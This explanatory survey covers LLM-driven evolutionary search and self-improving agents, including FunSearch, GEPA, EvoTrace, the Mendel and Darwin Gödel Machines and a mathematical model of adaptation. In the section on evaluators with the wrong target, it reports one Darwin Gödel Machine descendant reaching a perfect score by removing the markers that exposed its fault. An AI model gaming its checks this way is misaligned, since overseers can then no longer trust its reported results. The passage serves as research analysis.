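*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model produces the variation. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The points lie in an *n*-dimensional grid with three possible values for each coordinate. A fixed program built the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that didn't break the no-three-on-a-line rule.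 FunSearch evolved only the short function that assigned the priorities.

For each mutation, FunSearch picked two functions from its store, favouring short ones with high scores. It put the lower-scoring one first, labelled them versions 0 and 1, and had the model write the next version. Two examples worked better than one, and more than two added little. FunSearch then ran the new function and stored it with its score, unless it crashed, took too long or gave invalid output. The model's weights never changed. The model could compare the two functions, but the prompt included no explanation of why earlier attempts had failed.

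FunSearch still needed about a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better but slower one, relying on the tests to remove bad ideas. In eight dimensions, the system found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. The programs it produced were also readable. While studying one for a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates, and they used that symmetry to narrow the search and improve the result further.

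AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve code in any programming language. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model mutates some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the system compiles and ranks the new programs and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to its database.

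The user has to supply a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A language model removes much of the trial and error from writing variants, but people still have to work out what the score should measure.

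### GEPA: learning from the record of a failure

GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues published in July 2025, gives the language model much more information. It improves the prompts of an agent whose weights stay fixed, and each round proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the agent on three training tasks. Save its reasoning, tool calls and results, along with any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that the agent failed to find.
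3. Give all this to a language model along with the current prompt, and ask for new instructions. The request is to include any specialized facts about the task and any strategy that would work more generally.
4. Run the agent on the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

If the agent has several prompts, GEPA works on them in turn. In one experiment, an agent answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. After reading a summary of the first search results, it wrote a second search query. The original prompt for this step was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved prompt included advice that a score of 0 or 1 could not have conveyed. The advice was that the second search should look for what the first had missed, and that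 rephrasing the question would not help. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the agent should search for the region, such as the Madeira archipelago.

Three tasks are too few to test a change reliably. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each one, a change that does nothing still has a 34% chance of looking like an improvement. Before GEPA decides which prompts to build on, it gets a more reliable score from the larger validation set, which has 300 tasks on three of the six benchmarks.

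That decision uses a Pareto rule, which is based on scores on individual tasks as well as the average. For each validation task, GEPA finds the prompt or prompts with the best score. It sets aside any prompt that leads on no task or is dominated by another, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Each remaining prompt's chance of becoming the parent is proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads. Here is an invented example with scores out of 10.

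| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6.5 | 75% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 25% |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0% |

B and C have the same average, but A does at least as well as C on every task. B has an approach to task 4 that A lacks, so B is worth developing. A rule that always picked the best average would choose A every time and lose B's approach.

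Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule by running GEPA on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B and changing only how it chose parents. The average score rose by 12.4 points with the Pareto rule, 6.1 when GEPA always modified the best prompt, and 5.1 when it kept the top four prompts.

Good feedback alone therefore does not explain GEPA's results. A comparison with TextGrad, which also revises prompts from written feedback, supports this. With the same feedback and about the same number of attempts, TextGrad improved GPT-4.1 mini's average over six benchmarks by 6.1 points and GEPA improved it by 12.2. Neither comparison includes blind mutation of prompts, so we can't tell from them how much reading the failures contributes by itself.

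GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, averaging 54.9% to GRPO's 48.9%. It used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark, mostly for validation, while GRPO used 24,000. The exception was the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where GRPO reached 38% and GEPA 32%. This may be because better instructions help most when an agent doesn't know what a task requires, and mathematics problems already state that clearly.

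Prompts that GEPA had evolved using Qwen3 8B also helped another model, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points when used unchanged. But the same procedure can make an agent worse if the score rewards failure. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA added trivia about honey and the Nile to a prompt, which cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

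### What the changes consist of

A language model can raise a program's score by inventing new methods or by adjusting numbers. To tell which is happening, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the edits themselves. Its EvoTrace dataset records 121 runs of up to about 100 steps each, with 10,672 programs in total. The runs used five language models and four frameworks: GEPA, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy as it runs. Of the 16 tasks, six were mathematical problems in Python and ten were programming contest problems in C++. A companion tool, EvoReplay, lets researchers return to any point in a run and try something different.

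A language model sorted the edits into nine types. Many edits belonged to more than one.

| Type of edit | Example from the runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning of constants | Changing the cooling rate of a search procedure |
| Local refinement | Adding a bonus for boundary positions to a scoring formula |
| Architectural change | Replacing a search through many sizes with a direct rule |
| Composition | Adding a swap move to an existing search |
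| Efficiency | Replacing a full sort with a partial one |
| Bug fix | Checking for an invalid cost that the parent ignored |
| Pruning | Removing the final phase of a search |
| Refactor | Moving a definition to a better place |
| External dependency | Importing the numerical library JAX |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but others were more likely to raise the score. The odds of improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed an external dependency as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits, and 1.55 times as high for architectural edits. The 3.58 figure is the least certain because it comes from only 104 edits, and external dependency was the one label on which the model and a human checker did not agree well. Tuning was also useful, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among all edits.

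In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five steps earlier. In one program, a cooling rate went from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later went back, and then repeated the cycle. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, although some growth is expected as the list of deleted lines gets longer. The 30% may overstate how much working code came back unchanged because, according to an appendix to the study, it includes comments and lines in which only the numbers differ.

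To find out how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants, usually about six in each. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past results to choose which settings to try next, and allowed 24 tests per program. Tuning improved 22 of the programs. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best program from the end of the same run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, 100 steps of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program from partway through the run reached 0.886.

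Evolution had still produced the structure of those programs, and tuning did not change that structure. At least on the mathematical problems, an ordinary optimizer could largely replace the later part of the run, when the language model was often adjusting numbers one guess at a time.

Steps that set a new best score were partly repeatable. For 36 such steps, the researchers gave a model the original prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, and they recovered a median of 76% of the original program's score, although their text almost never matched the original. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from what the prompt contained by then, and less from a single lucky answer.

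Some gains did not carry over to new tests. The contest problems have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which determine the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 combinations of framework and problem on the private tests. They counted a case as overfitting if the public score rose while the private one fell. They report that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their own counts show three: EvoX (three of eight), OpenEvolve (three of nine) and ShinkaEvolve (two of six). GEPA overfitted on one of seven. The private score improved in nine of the 30 cases, fell in nine and didn't change in twelve. Many of the losses were tiny, but three exceeded 200 rating points.

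These runs evolved programs that solve particular problems, so the proportions may not hold for agents. An agent's scaffold also has constants, such as time limits and the number of retries, but much of what varies in an agent is prose, which has few numbers to tune. Agents' scores also tend to vary more between identical runs, which would make the effects of small adjustments harder to detect.

### The habits of the model

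An informed mutation operator, such as a language model, saves trials because it avoids most of the changes that could never work. But unlike random noise, a language model tends to propose familiar kinds of edit, so it may also miss good changes that are unusual.

Pelleriti and colleagues saw large differences of this kind on a single contest problem. They measured the share of changed lines that only altered the numbers in a line the run had deleted earlier. The share was 44% with Gemini 3 Flash, 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20% with DeepSeek's reasoning model. When the DeepSeek model wrote out the whole program each time instead of a list of edits, its share dropped to 2%, which is proportionally a larger change than any difference between the models.

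The evidence that such habits narrow a search is indirect, because none of these studies ran the same search with informed and blind mutation and compared the range of solutions. But the repeated edits and the preference for tuning suggest that a model can use many of its attempts on small variations of existing solutions. Using several models, or sometimes asking for a complete rewrite, should widen the range of proposals. Once a promising structure exists, an ordinary optimizer can set its constants in a few dozen tests, so the language model can work on structural changes. Pelleriti and colleagues also suggest filtering out proposals that restore deleted code, or showing the model what earlier versions removed, though they have not tested either idea.

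## What descendants inherit

By the time a variant becomes a parent, it has usually attempted some tasks and may have written notes about them. The designer has to decide how much of this experience its children receive, and can draw on three models from biology.

- In *Darwinian inheritance*, a child receives what its parent inherited, with changes that do not depend on anything the parent experienced.
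- In *Lamarckian inheritance*, a child also receives improvements that its parent learned.
- In the *Baldwin effect*, parents that learn well leave more children, but they pass on none of what they learned.

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that animals pass on changes they acquire through use and disuse. Darwin accepted a version of this idea (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023, *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*). The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that evolution could work without such inheritance, because the ability to learn already helps an animal survive and reproduce. Biologists later rejected Lamarck's mechanism because they knew of nothing that could carry acquired changes to offspring, although work on epigenetics has partly reopened the question. Software does not have this problem, because a program can copy notes or weights to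 its descendants as easily as code.

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 practice bugs with an empty memory and 16 after writing notes, while agent Y solves 13 and then 14. A Darwinian scheme tests both without notes and picks Y. A Lamarckian scheme tests them after learning, picks X and copies its notes along with its scaffold, so the child starts at about 16. A Baldwinian scheme also picks X but copies only the scaffold, so the child starts at 12 with X's ability to learn. It has to repeat the learning, but it doesn't inherit any bad notes, such as the distance shortcut that one agent saved as a reliable method.

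Passing on notes is already common. *FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had an agent build a library of lessons from its successes and failures, and found that other agents could inherit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is Lamarckian in a weaker sense. Its language model reads the record of a parent's failure before rewriting the code, so the parent's experience shapes what the child inherits even though the child never receives the record.

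### How learning can steer evolution

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built the first computer model of the Baldwin effect in 1987. As *How to Shift Bias* describes it, each of 1,000 individuals had 20 genes, and each gene either set a switch to open or closed or left it undecided. Only one combination of the 20 switches was useful. An individual could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided switches, and it scored higher the sooner it found that combination.

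Without learning, there are almost no differences in fitness for selection to act on. A random combination is correct about once in a million, and an individual with 19 correct genes scores no better than one with none. With learning, an individual with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones has 1,024 combinations to try, so 1,000 guesses give it about a 62% chance of success. One with 16 correct genes and four undecided ones needs only about 16 guesses. Individuals with more correct genes therefore tend to score higher, although their children inherit the undecided genes as undecided. After 50 generations, the average fitness was about 11.6 on a scale from 1 to 20, compared with an expected 1 without learning.

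*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reran the model until every individual had the same genes, and found that learning made the correct genes a million times more likely to take over. But this model suits the effect unusually well, because nearly correct individuals get no credit without learning. On a coding benchmark, an agent scores for each task it solves, so selection can often make progress without help from learning. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) disputes that the effect speeds up evolution at all.

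The effect has also been useful in training neural networks. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) evolved networks' starting weights and learning settings so that they would learn new tasks well. The results were competitive with MAML, a standard method for the same purpose. However, *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) cautions that evolving some layers of a network and training others does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect. An experimenter also has to show that the learning changed what evolved.

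Which kind of inheritance works best depends on how demanding learning is and how fast the environment changes. Thomsen and Rasmussen simulated simple agents that had to match a string of bits in their environment and gather resources before they could reproduce. In a constant environment, Lamarckian agents improved fastest when learning demanded little, and Darwinian agents when it demanded a lot. Lamarckian agents also did best in a rapidly changing environment, but in a slowly changing one, learning became a burden and Darwinian agents did best. Baldwinian agents usually ranked between the two. However, *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) cites an analysis that found settings where Baldwinian evolution beats Lamarckian.

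### Population-based training

Population-based training is a clear case of Lamarckian inheritance, because it copies a network's learned weights to other networks. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained many networks side by side, each with its own weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step).

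1. Each network trains for a while with its own settings.
2. The system scores it on the measure that matters, such as its reward in a game.
3. A network in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies those of a random network in the top 20%.
4. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random and resumes training.

A toy problem shows why copying the weights helps. Two workers each train a pair of numbers that start at 0.9 and should end at zero, but one worker's training signal covers only the first number and the other's only the second. Alone, each worker gets one number to zero and stops, scoring about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. They reach the best score when the weaker worker copies the better one's numbers every few steps and then slightly changes its own direction of training, and most of the benefit comes from the copying.

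The main experiments compared population-based training with training the same number of networks under random fixed hyperparameters. Population-based training raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level on 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small StarCraft II tasks. Copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying either alone. Training with fixed hyperparameters taken from the end of a run also did worse than letting them change during training, so much of the benefit came from the sequence of hyperparameters. Populations of ten or fewer gave unreliable results, while 20 to 40 networks were usually enough.

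Copying's weakness is that it favours whatever scores best now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep it high for much of training, whereas population-based training can lower it too early and end with a worse network. In one translation experiment, however, Jaderberg and colleagues slightly beat a carefully tuned schedule with population-based training.

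### Sharing experience between lineages

A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine learns from the experience of one parent. Two systems from 2026 let a child use the experience of other agents too.

The first is the Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, *Mendel Gödel Machine*, 2026), which builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its archive keeps each agent's code and a record of every task attempt. To make a new variant, it chooses at random from three operations, leaving out any that the archive's records don't allow.

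- *Clonal mutation* gives the agent the record of one failed task and asks it to improve its code. Earlier systems worked this way.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* gives it records of two of its own tasks, including at least one failure, and asks for a change that addresses the pattern. In biology, a reaction norm is the way one genotype turns out in different environments.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* gives it records of the same task from two agents in different lineages. If only one of them failed, that agent is the one to change.

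In hybridization, an agent reads how another agent behaved and adapts the useful part to its own code, rather than splicing the two programs together. The system also favours tasks that some agent has already failed, so that different lineages often attempt the same ones. Their attempts can then be compared from existing records, without extra tests.

Comparing records can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold and one is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random after a single failure has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to 50%. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the Mendel Gödel Machine had no advantage when comparisons did not make a successful repair more likely.

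In the main experiments, both methods used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 code changes.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
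| Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The tests used small subsets, and the five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to three tasks. The Polyglot result is stronger because the evolved agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 tasks. The same scaffold reached 96.9% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the original model.

How much each operation contributed is less certain. Without reaction-norm mutation, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 79.7%. Without hybridization, it fell to 74.6%, below the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither operation. Reaction-norm mutation may do harm by itself, but the result is at least as likely to be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs.

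The second system, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), shares experience between agents at every step. It selects two parents at a time and pools their records. Each parent contributes its past code changes, its attempt at a task it had not solved, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both agents read the whole pool, and each then modifies its own code. Weng and colleagues compared the system with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced the same number of agents, but in which each agent saw only its own records.

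Sharing raised the best score on Polyglot from 68.3% to 88.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the reported scores are 56.7% without sharing and 71.0% with it, but the two may have been measured on different numbers of tasks. No whole number of solved tasks out of the full 500 gives 56.7%, though 34 out of 60 does. A score of 71.0% is possible with 500 tasks but not with 60.

The agents' tools provide the best evidence that sharing itself helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool changes that drove the improvement. The best agent with sharing had eight, while the best agent without it had five. The four changes that the second agent lacked had all appeared in other branches of the population, where it could not use them. The best agent with sharing also drew on 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the best agent without it, but this is partly because it had two parents at each step. In another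 test, agents repaired a deliberately inserted bug in an average of 1.4 rounds with sharing and 5 without. The sharing agent could learn from a partner that did not have the bug.

A shared pool can also spread a mistake to every lineage that uses it, and it makes the lineages' attempts less independent.

### Training a model on evolved workflows

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS) turns evolved instructions into a change in the model's weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the tasks, judge the results and improve the instructions. The instructions describe a workflow in which one copy of the model delegates work to others, including each copy's role, what it must report back, and the order of the calls.

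1. For each training task, the model tries a workflow, compares the result with the best so far, keeps the better workflow and uses the feedback to write another.
2. It carries out the task 18 times with the best workflow and ranks the results.
3. The system trains the model on the records of the top 15 attempts, after removing the workflow from the prompt.
4. The trained model takes over all three roles, and the cycle starts again.

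The search in step 1 has one parent and one offspring at a time, as in the 1965 work on finite-state machines. Step 3 makes the inheritance Lamarckian, because the model learns to do unprompted what it previously did only when the workflow required it. In 110 runs without a workflow, the original model delegated work once. It did so in 48 runs after one cycle and in 87 after two.

Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the results on three research tasks excluded from training. The trained model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original after one cycle and 69.9% after two. It also wrote better workflows, although it was trained only on attempts at tasks. When the original model carried out its own workflows and those of the first-cycle model, the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of comparisons. The first change therefore improved part of the process that produced the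 second, which is self-improvement in the strict sense.

However, the inheritance was incomplete. Without a workflow, the first-cycle model won only 17.3% of comparisons with the best attempts made with one. Results on public benchmarks were mixed.

| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
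| AstaBench, hard tasks (out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (1 = best human) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The first four benchmarks involve research or data analysis, and the last two, where scores fell slightly, involve coding and command-line work. The clearest gain was on MLR-Bench, where the agent has to write a research paper and a missing paper scores zero. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the final model delivered 50, but the average score of the delivered papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. None of these runs used delegation, so on this benchmark the model seems to have inherited a tendency to finish the task more than an ability to coordinate a team.

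### A model of the speed of adaptation

These systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much inheritance matters. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model where each starts from the same population.

Every individual chooses action *a* or action *b*. In each generation the environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Individuals that chose the rewarded action have *m* offspring and the rest have none. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when *a* succeeds and *m*(1 − *f*) when *b* succeeds. Its average logarithmic growth is

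log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = *p*. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded, even if *a* was usually better. *Growth regret* is the amount by which a lineage falls short of the maximum:

*R*(*f*) = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For AI agents, *f* stands for an agent's inherited configuration, and regret is the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance.

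Suppose the optimum moves from 0.5 to 0.6. A few individuals already have *f* = 0.6, and the rest still have *f* = 0.5. The regret of the old behaviour, which Lo and Zhao call Δ, is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. This is also the growth advantage of the lineage with *f* = 0.6.

In Darwinian evolution, both lineages keep their behaviour and the adapted one gradually takes over. The population's average distance from the optimum shrinks at rate Δ. Close to the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of that distance, so it shrinks at rate 2Δ, or about 0.04.

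In Lamarckian evolution, the old lineage also learns. In each generation, it closes a fraction λ of its remaining distance to the optimum and passes the result to its descendants. Regret shrinks exponentially at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ) per generation, which is about 0.21 when λ is 0.1.

In agent-directed evolution, the old lineage makes *n* variants of itself in each generation before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining distance, anywhere from zero to a maximum of ρ, and an evaluator keeps the closest one. This adds 2*G* to the Lamarckian rate, where

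*G* = E[−log(1 − ρ*U*\*)]

and *U*\* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. If a variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), *G* is simply 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For ten variants this is 2.93, which gives a total rate of about 6.1.

A rate of κ means regret falls by a factor of *e*^κ per generation in the long run. In this example, it falls by about 4% per generation under Darwinian evolution and 19% under Lamarckian evolution. Under agent-directed evolution, it typically falls to about 1/430 of its previous value each generation. Darwinian evolution also starts slowly if the adapted lineage is rare. If that lineage begins as one individual in 10,000, the formula gives a delay of roughly 460 generations.

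The gain from search depends heavily on ρ, which is smaller for harder problems. These are the total rates with λ still at 0.1.

| Most of the gap that one variant can close | 1 variant | 10 variants | Limit with unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.21 | 6.07 | none |
| 50% | 0.82 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

If each variant can close at most half the gap, the best of a million can't close more than half. Ten variants already get most of the possible benefit. An agent with limited resources should therefore try fewer variants per generation on harder problems, meaning those with a lower ρ. When each variant adds 5% of the base resources a generation uses, the most efficient number of variants is nine if ρ is 1, five if it is 0.5 and three if it is 0.2.

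### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The Darwinian case has no mutation. If nobody starts with the new best behaviour, the population can never reach it, whereas even a simple evolutionary algorithm would produce new behaviours. Selection in the model is also slow because lineages spread only through their own growth, while in population-based training a poor network can copy a good one immediately. So part of the Darwinian disadvantage comes from comparing natural selection, which has no evaluator, with a search that has one.

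The ranking of the other two also follows largely from the set-up. Agent-directed evolution is Lamarckian evolution with an extra step that can never do harm, so it has to be faster. Lamarckian evolution beats Darwinian whenever λ exceeds 1 − *e*^−Δ, which is only about 0.02 here. But learning in the model always moves toward the optimum, whereas real agents also save bad notes, which their children can inherit.

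The calculation also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, whereas many real changes to code or prompts make an agent worse. This matters less if the evaluator is perfect. With ρ = 1, if half of the ten variants are useless on average and the evaluator always rejects them, keeping the parent if necessary, the rate falls from 6.1 to about 4.7. If all the variants are good but the evaluator picks one at random, the rate falls to 2.2, the same as for a single variant, so the benefit of making more variants depends on how well the evaluator can identify the best one.

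The model also assumes that λ and ρ stay constant as the agent improves. Each generation can then close the same share of the remaining gap, so improvement never gets harder in relative terms. A rate of 6.1 is best read as the result of favourable assumptions, not as a forecast for any real system.

### Search toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. For example, the best behaviour might still be 0.6 while learning and search both aim for 0.7.

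The agent approaches 0.7 as fast as it would have approached the right target. Its regret, as measured by the evaluator, shrinks at the same rate of 6.1, and still shrinks faster with extra variants.

Second, its true regret never disappears. It rises from 0.020 at *f* = 0.5 to about 0.023 at *f* = 0.7, where the agent settles, so the agent ends up slightly worse than it began even as its measured performance becomes nearly perfect. More search cannot correct this and leaves less time to notice it. With learning alone, the agent would take about seven generations to reach *f* = 0.6, so an independent test might catch it near its best. With ten variants per generation, *f* would typically be about 0.69 after the first generation.

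Third, the population can recover if some individuals have kept the right behaviour. Natural selection depends on actual reproduction, not on the evaluator, so their lineage eventually takes over. Regret then shrinks at a rate equal to twice the true regret of the wrong target, or about 0.045 per generation in this example. Smaller errors do less harm but take longer to correct. With a target of 0.61, the population would need about 1,650 generations to halve its regret.

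Recovering from an evaluator's mistake requires a second source of selection that does not share that mistake. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score that rewards a change also helps choose the next parents. One descendant reached a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed its fault. A lineage that kept the right behaviour would score lower and so have fewer descendants.

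## Which variants to keep and which to build on

A search that always modifies its best variant can get stuck. Suppose an agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets a new file editor, and its score falls to 45% because its prompt still describes the old one. Rewriting the prompt as well would raise the score to 60%. But this search goes back to the 50% agent and never rewrites the 45% agent's prompt. Evolutionary researchers call a variant like the 45% agent a *stepping stone*, because it is valuable for the better variants that can be built from it.

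Keeping every variant and picking parents uniformly at random causes the opposite problem, because few modifications build on the best variants. With 40 stored variants, the best one gets about one modification in 40, and every modification has to be tested. The designer therefore has to decide which variants to keep and how to divide a limited number of attempts among them.

### Always building on the best

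In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) describe a system that gives every attempt to the current leader. It stores all earlier versions with their results, but the version with the highest score always writes the next one, after looking through the stored results for something to improve. The score combines ability with cost and speed:

*U* = 0.5 × (share of tasks solved) + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

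Cost and time are measured per task and capped at $10 and 300 seconds. Running out of time halves the score. The weights can change which version ranks highest. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks at $5 and 240 seconds each would score 0.425, while one that solves 40% at $2 and 150 seconds each would score 0.525 and become the parent.

Over 15 iterations costing about $7,000, the success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing, since the five-minute limit had probably held down the starting score. Version 13 fell to 27%, but version 14 reached 53%, so the drop did not last.

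The system was less able to move on from a bad idea. Robeyns and colleagues found that early proposals strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. When a run's first proposals focused too heavily on caching open files, for example, its later proposals tended to be worse. The researchers expected this influence to make results vary more between runs, but they report only one run on these tasks.

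### Archives, islands and grids

Other methods protect some variants that are not currently the best.

| Method | What the search keeps | Possible parents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lineage | The best or latest variant, sometimes with a record of the others | Only that variant | Getting stuck |
| Open archive | Every working variant | Any of them, usually with better odds for high scorers | Spreading attempts too thinly |
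| Islands | Several separate populations | Members of the same island, including migrants | Repeating the same work on each island |
| MAP-Elites grid | The best variant of each kind | The variant in any filled cell | Having more cells than the budget can fill |

In an island model, several populations start from the same program and evolve separately. If one gets stuck on a mediocre approach, another may still find a better one, and occasional migration between populations spreads good solutions. FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve both use island models.

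MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts solutions into a grid. The designer chooses some features and splits each into bands, and each combination of bands gets a cell. A new variant competes only with the occupant of its cell. If one feature were cost per task, a cheap agent that solves 40% of its tasks could survive alongside an expensive one that solves 60%.

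Filling a grid with agents is expensive because each agent has to be tested. Three features with five bands each make 125 cells. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, so testing one agent for each cell would cost almost $44,000. GEPA's Pareto rule preserves variety without a grid, so the designer doesn't have to define the kinds of variants to keep.

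### The Darwin Gödel Machine's algorithm

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an open archive, which starts with a single agent. It makes each new variant as follows.

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Give OpenAI's o1 model the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed, along with the attempted solution and the test results. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue, the usual format for requesting a change to a software project.
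3. Have the parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, make that change to its own code.
4. Test the new variant.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

Testing happens in stages so that weak variants use less compute. On SWE-bench, every variant first attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A variant that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive attempts another 140. The first 60 tasks all come from two projects, Django and Sphinx, so most of the search relies on a narrow sample of software.

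The parent rule favours variants with high scores and few children. Each variant gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is its score from 0 to 1 and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises with the score and equals one half at a score of 0.5. A variant's chance of selection is its share of the total weight.

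| Score | Working children | Sigmoid of score | 1/(1 + *n*) | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

If the best of these three had no children, it would have a 61% chance of being the next parent. With one working child, it would fall slightly behind the untried variant at 0.4, but it would need ten to fall behind the one at 0.2. In the earlier file editor example, the 50% agent has one child and the 45% agent has none, so the 45% agent would have a 60% chance of being the next parent.

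The sigmoid flattens at high scores, so a variant that scores 0.9 gets only 3% more weight than one that scores 0.8. Among strong agents, the rule therefore depends almost entirely on how many children each agent has. This mattered little in 2025, when the first agent solved 20% of its tasks, but it would matter for the stronger agents of 2026.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's results

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each benchmark. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 Polyglot tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best evolved agent scored 30.7%. Some drop from 38.0% was likely because the search had selected that agent for its high score on the 50 tasks.

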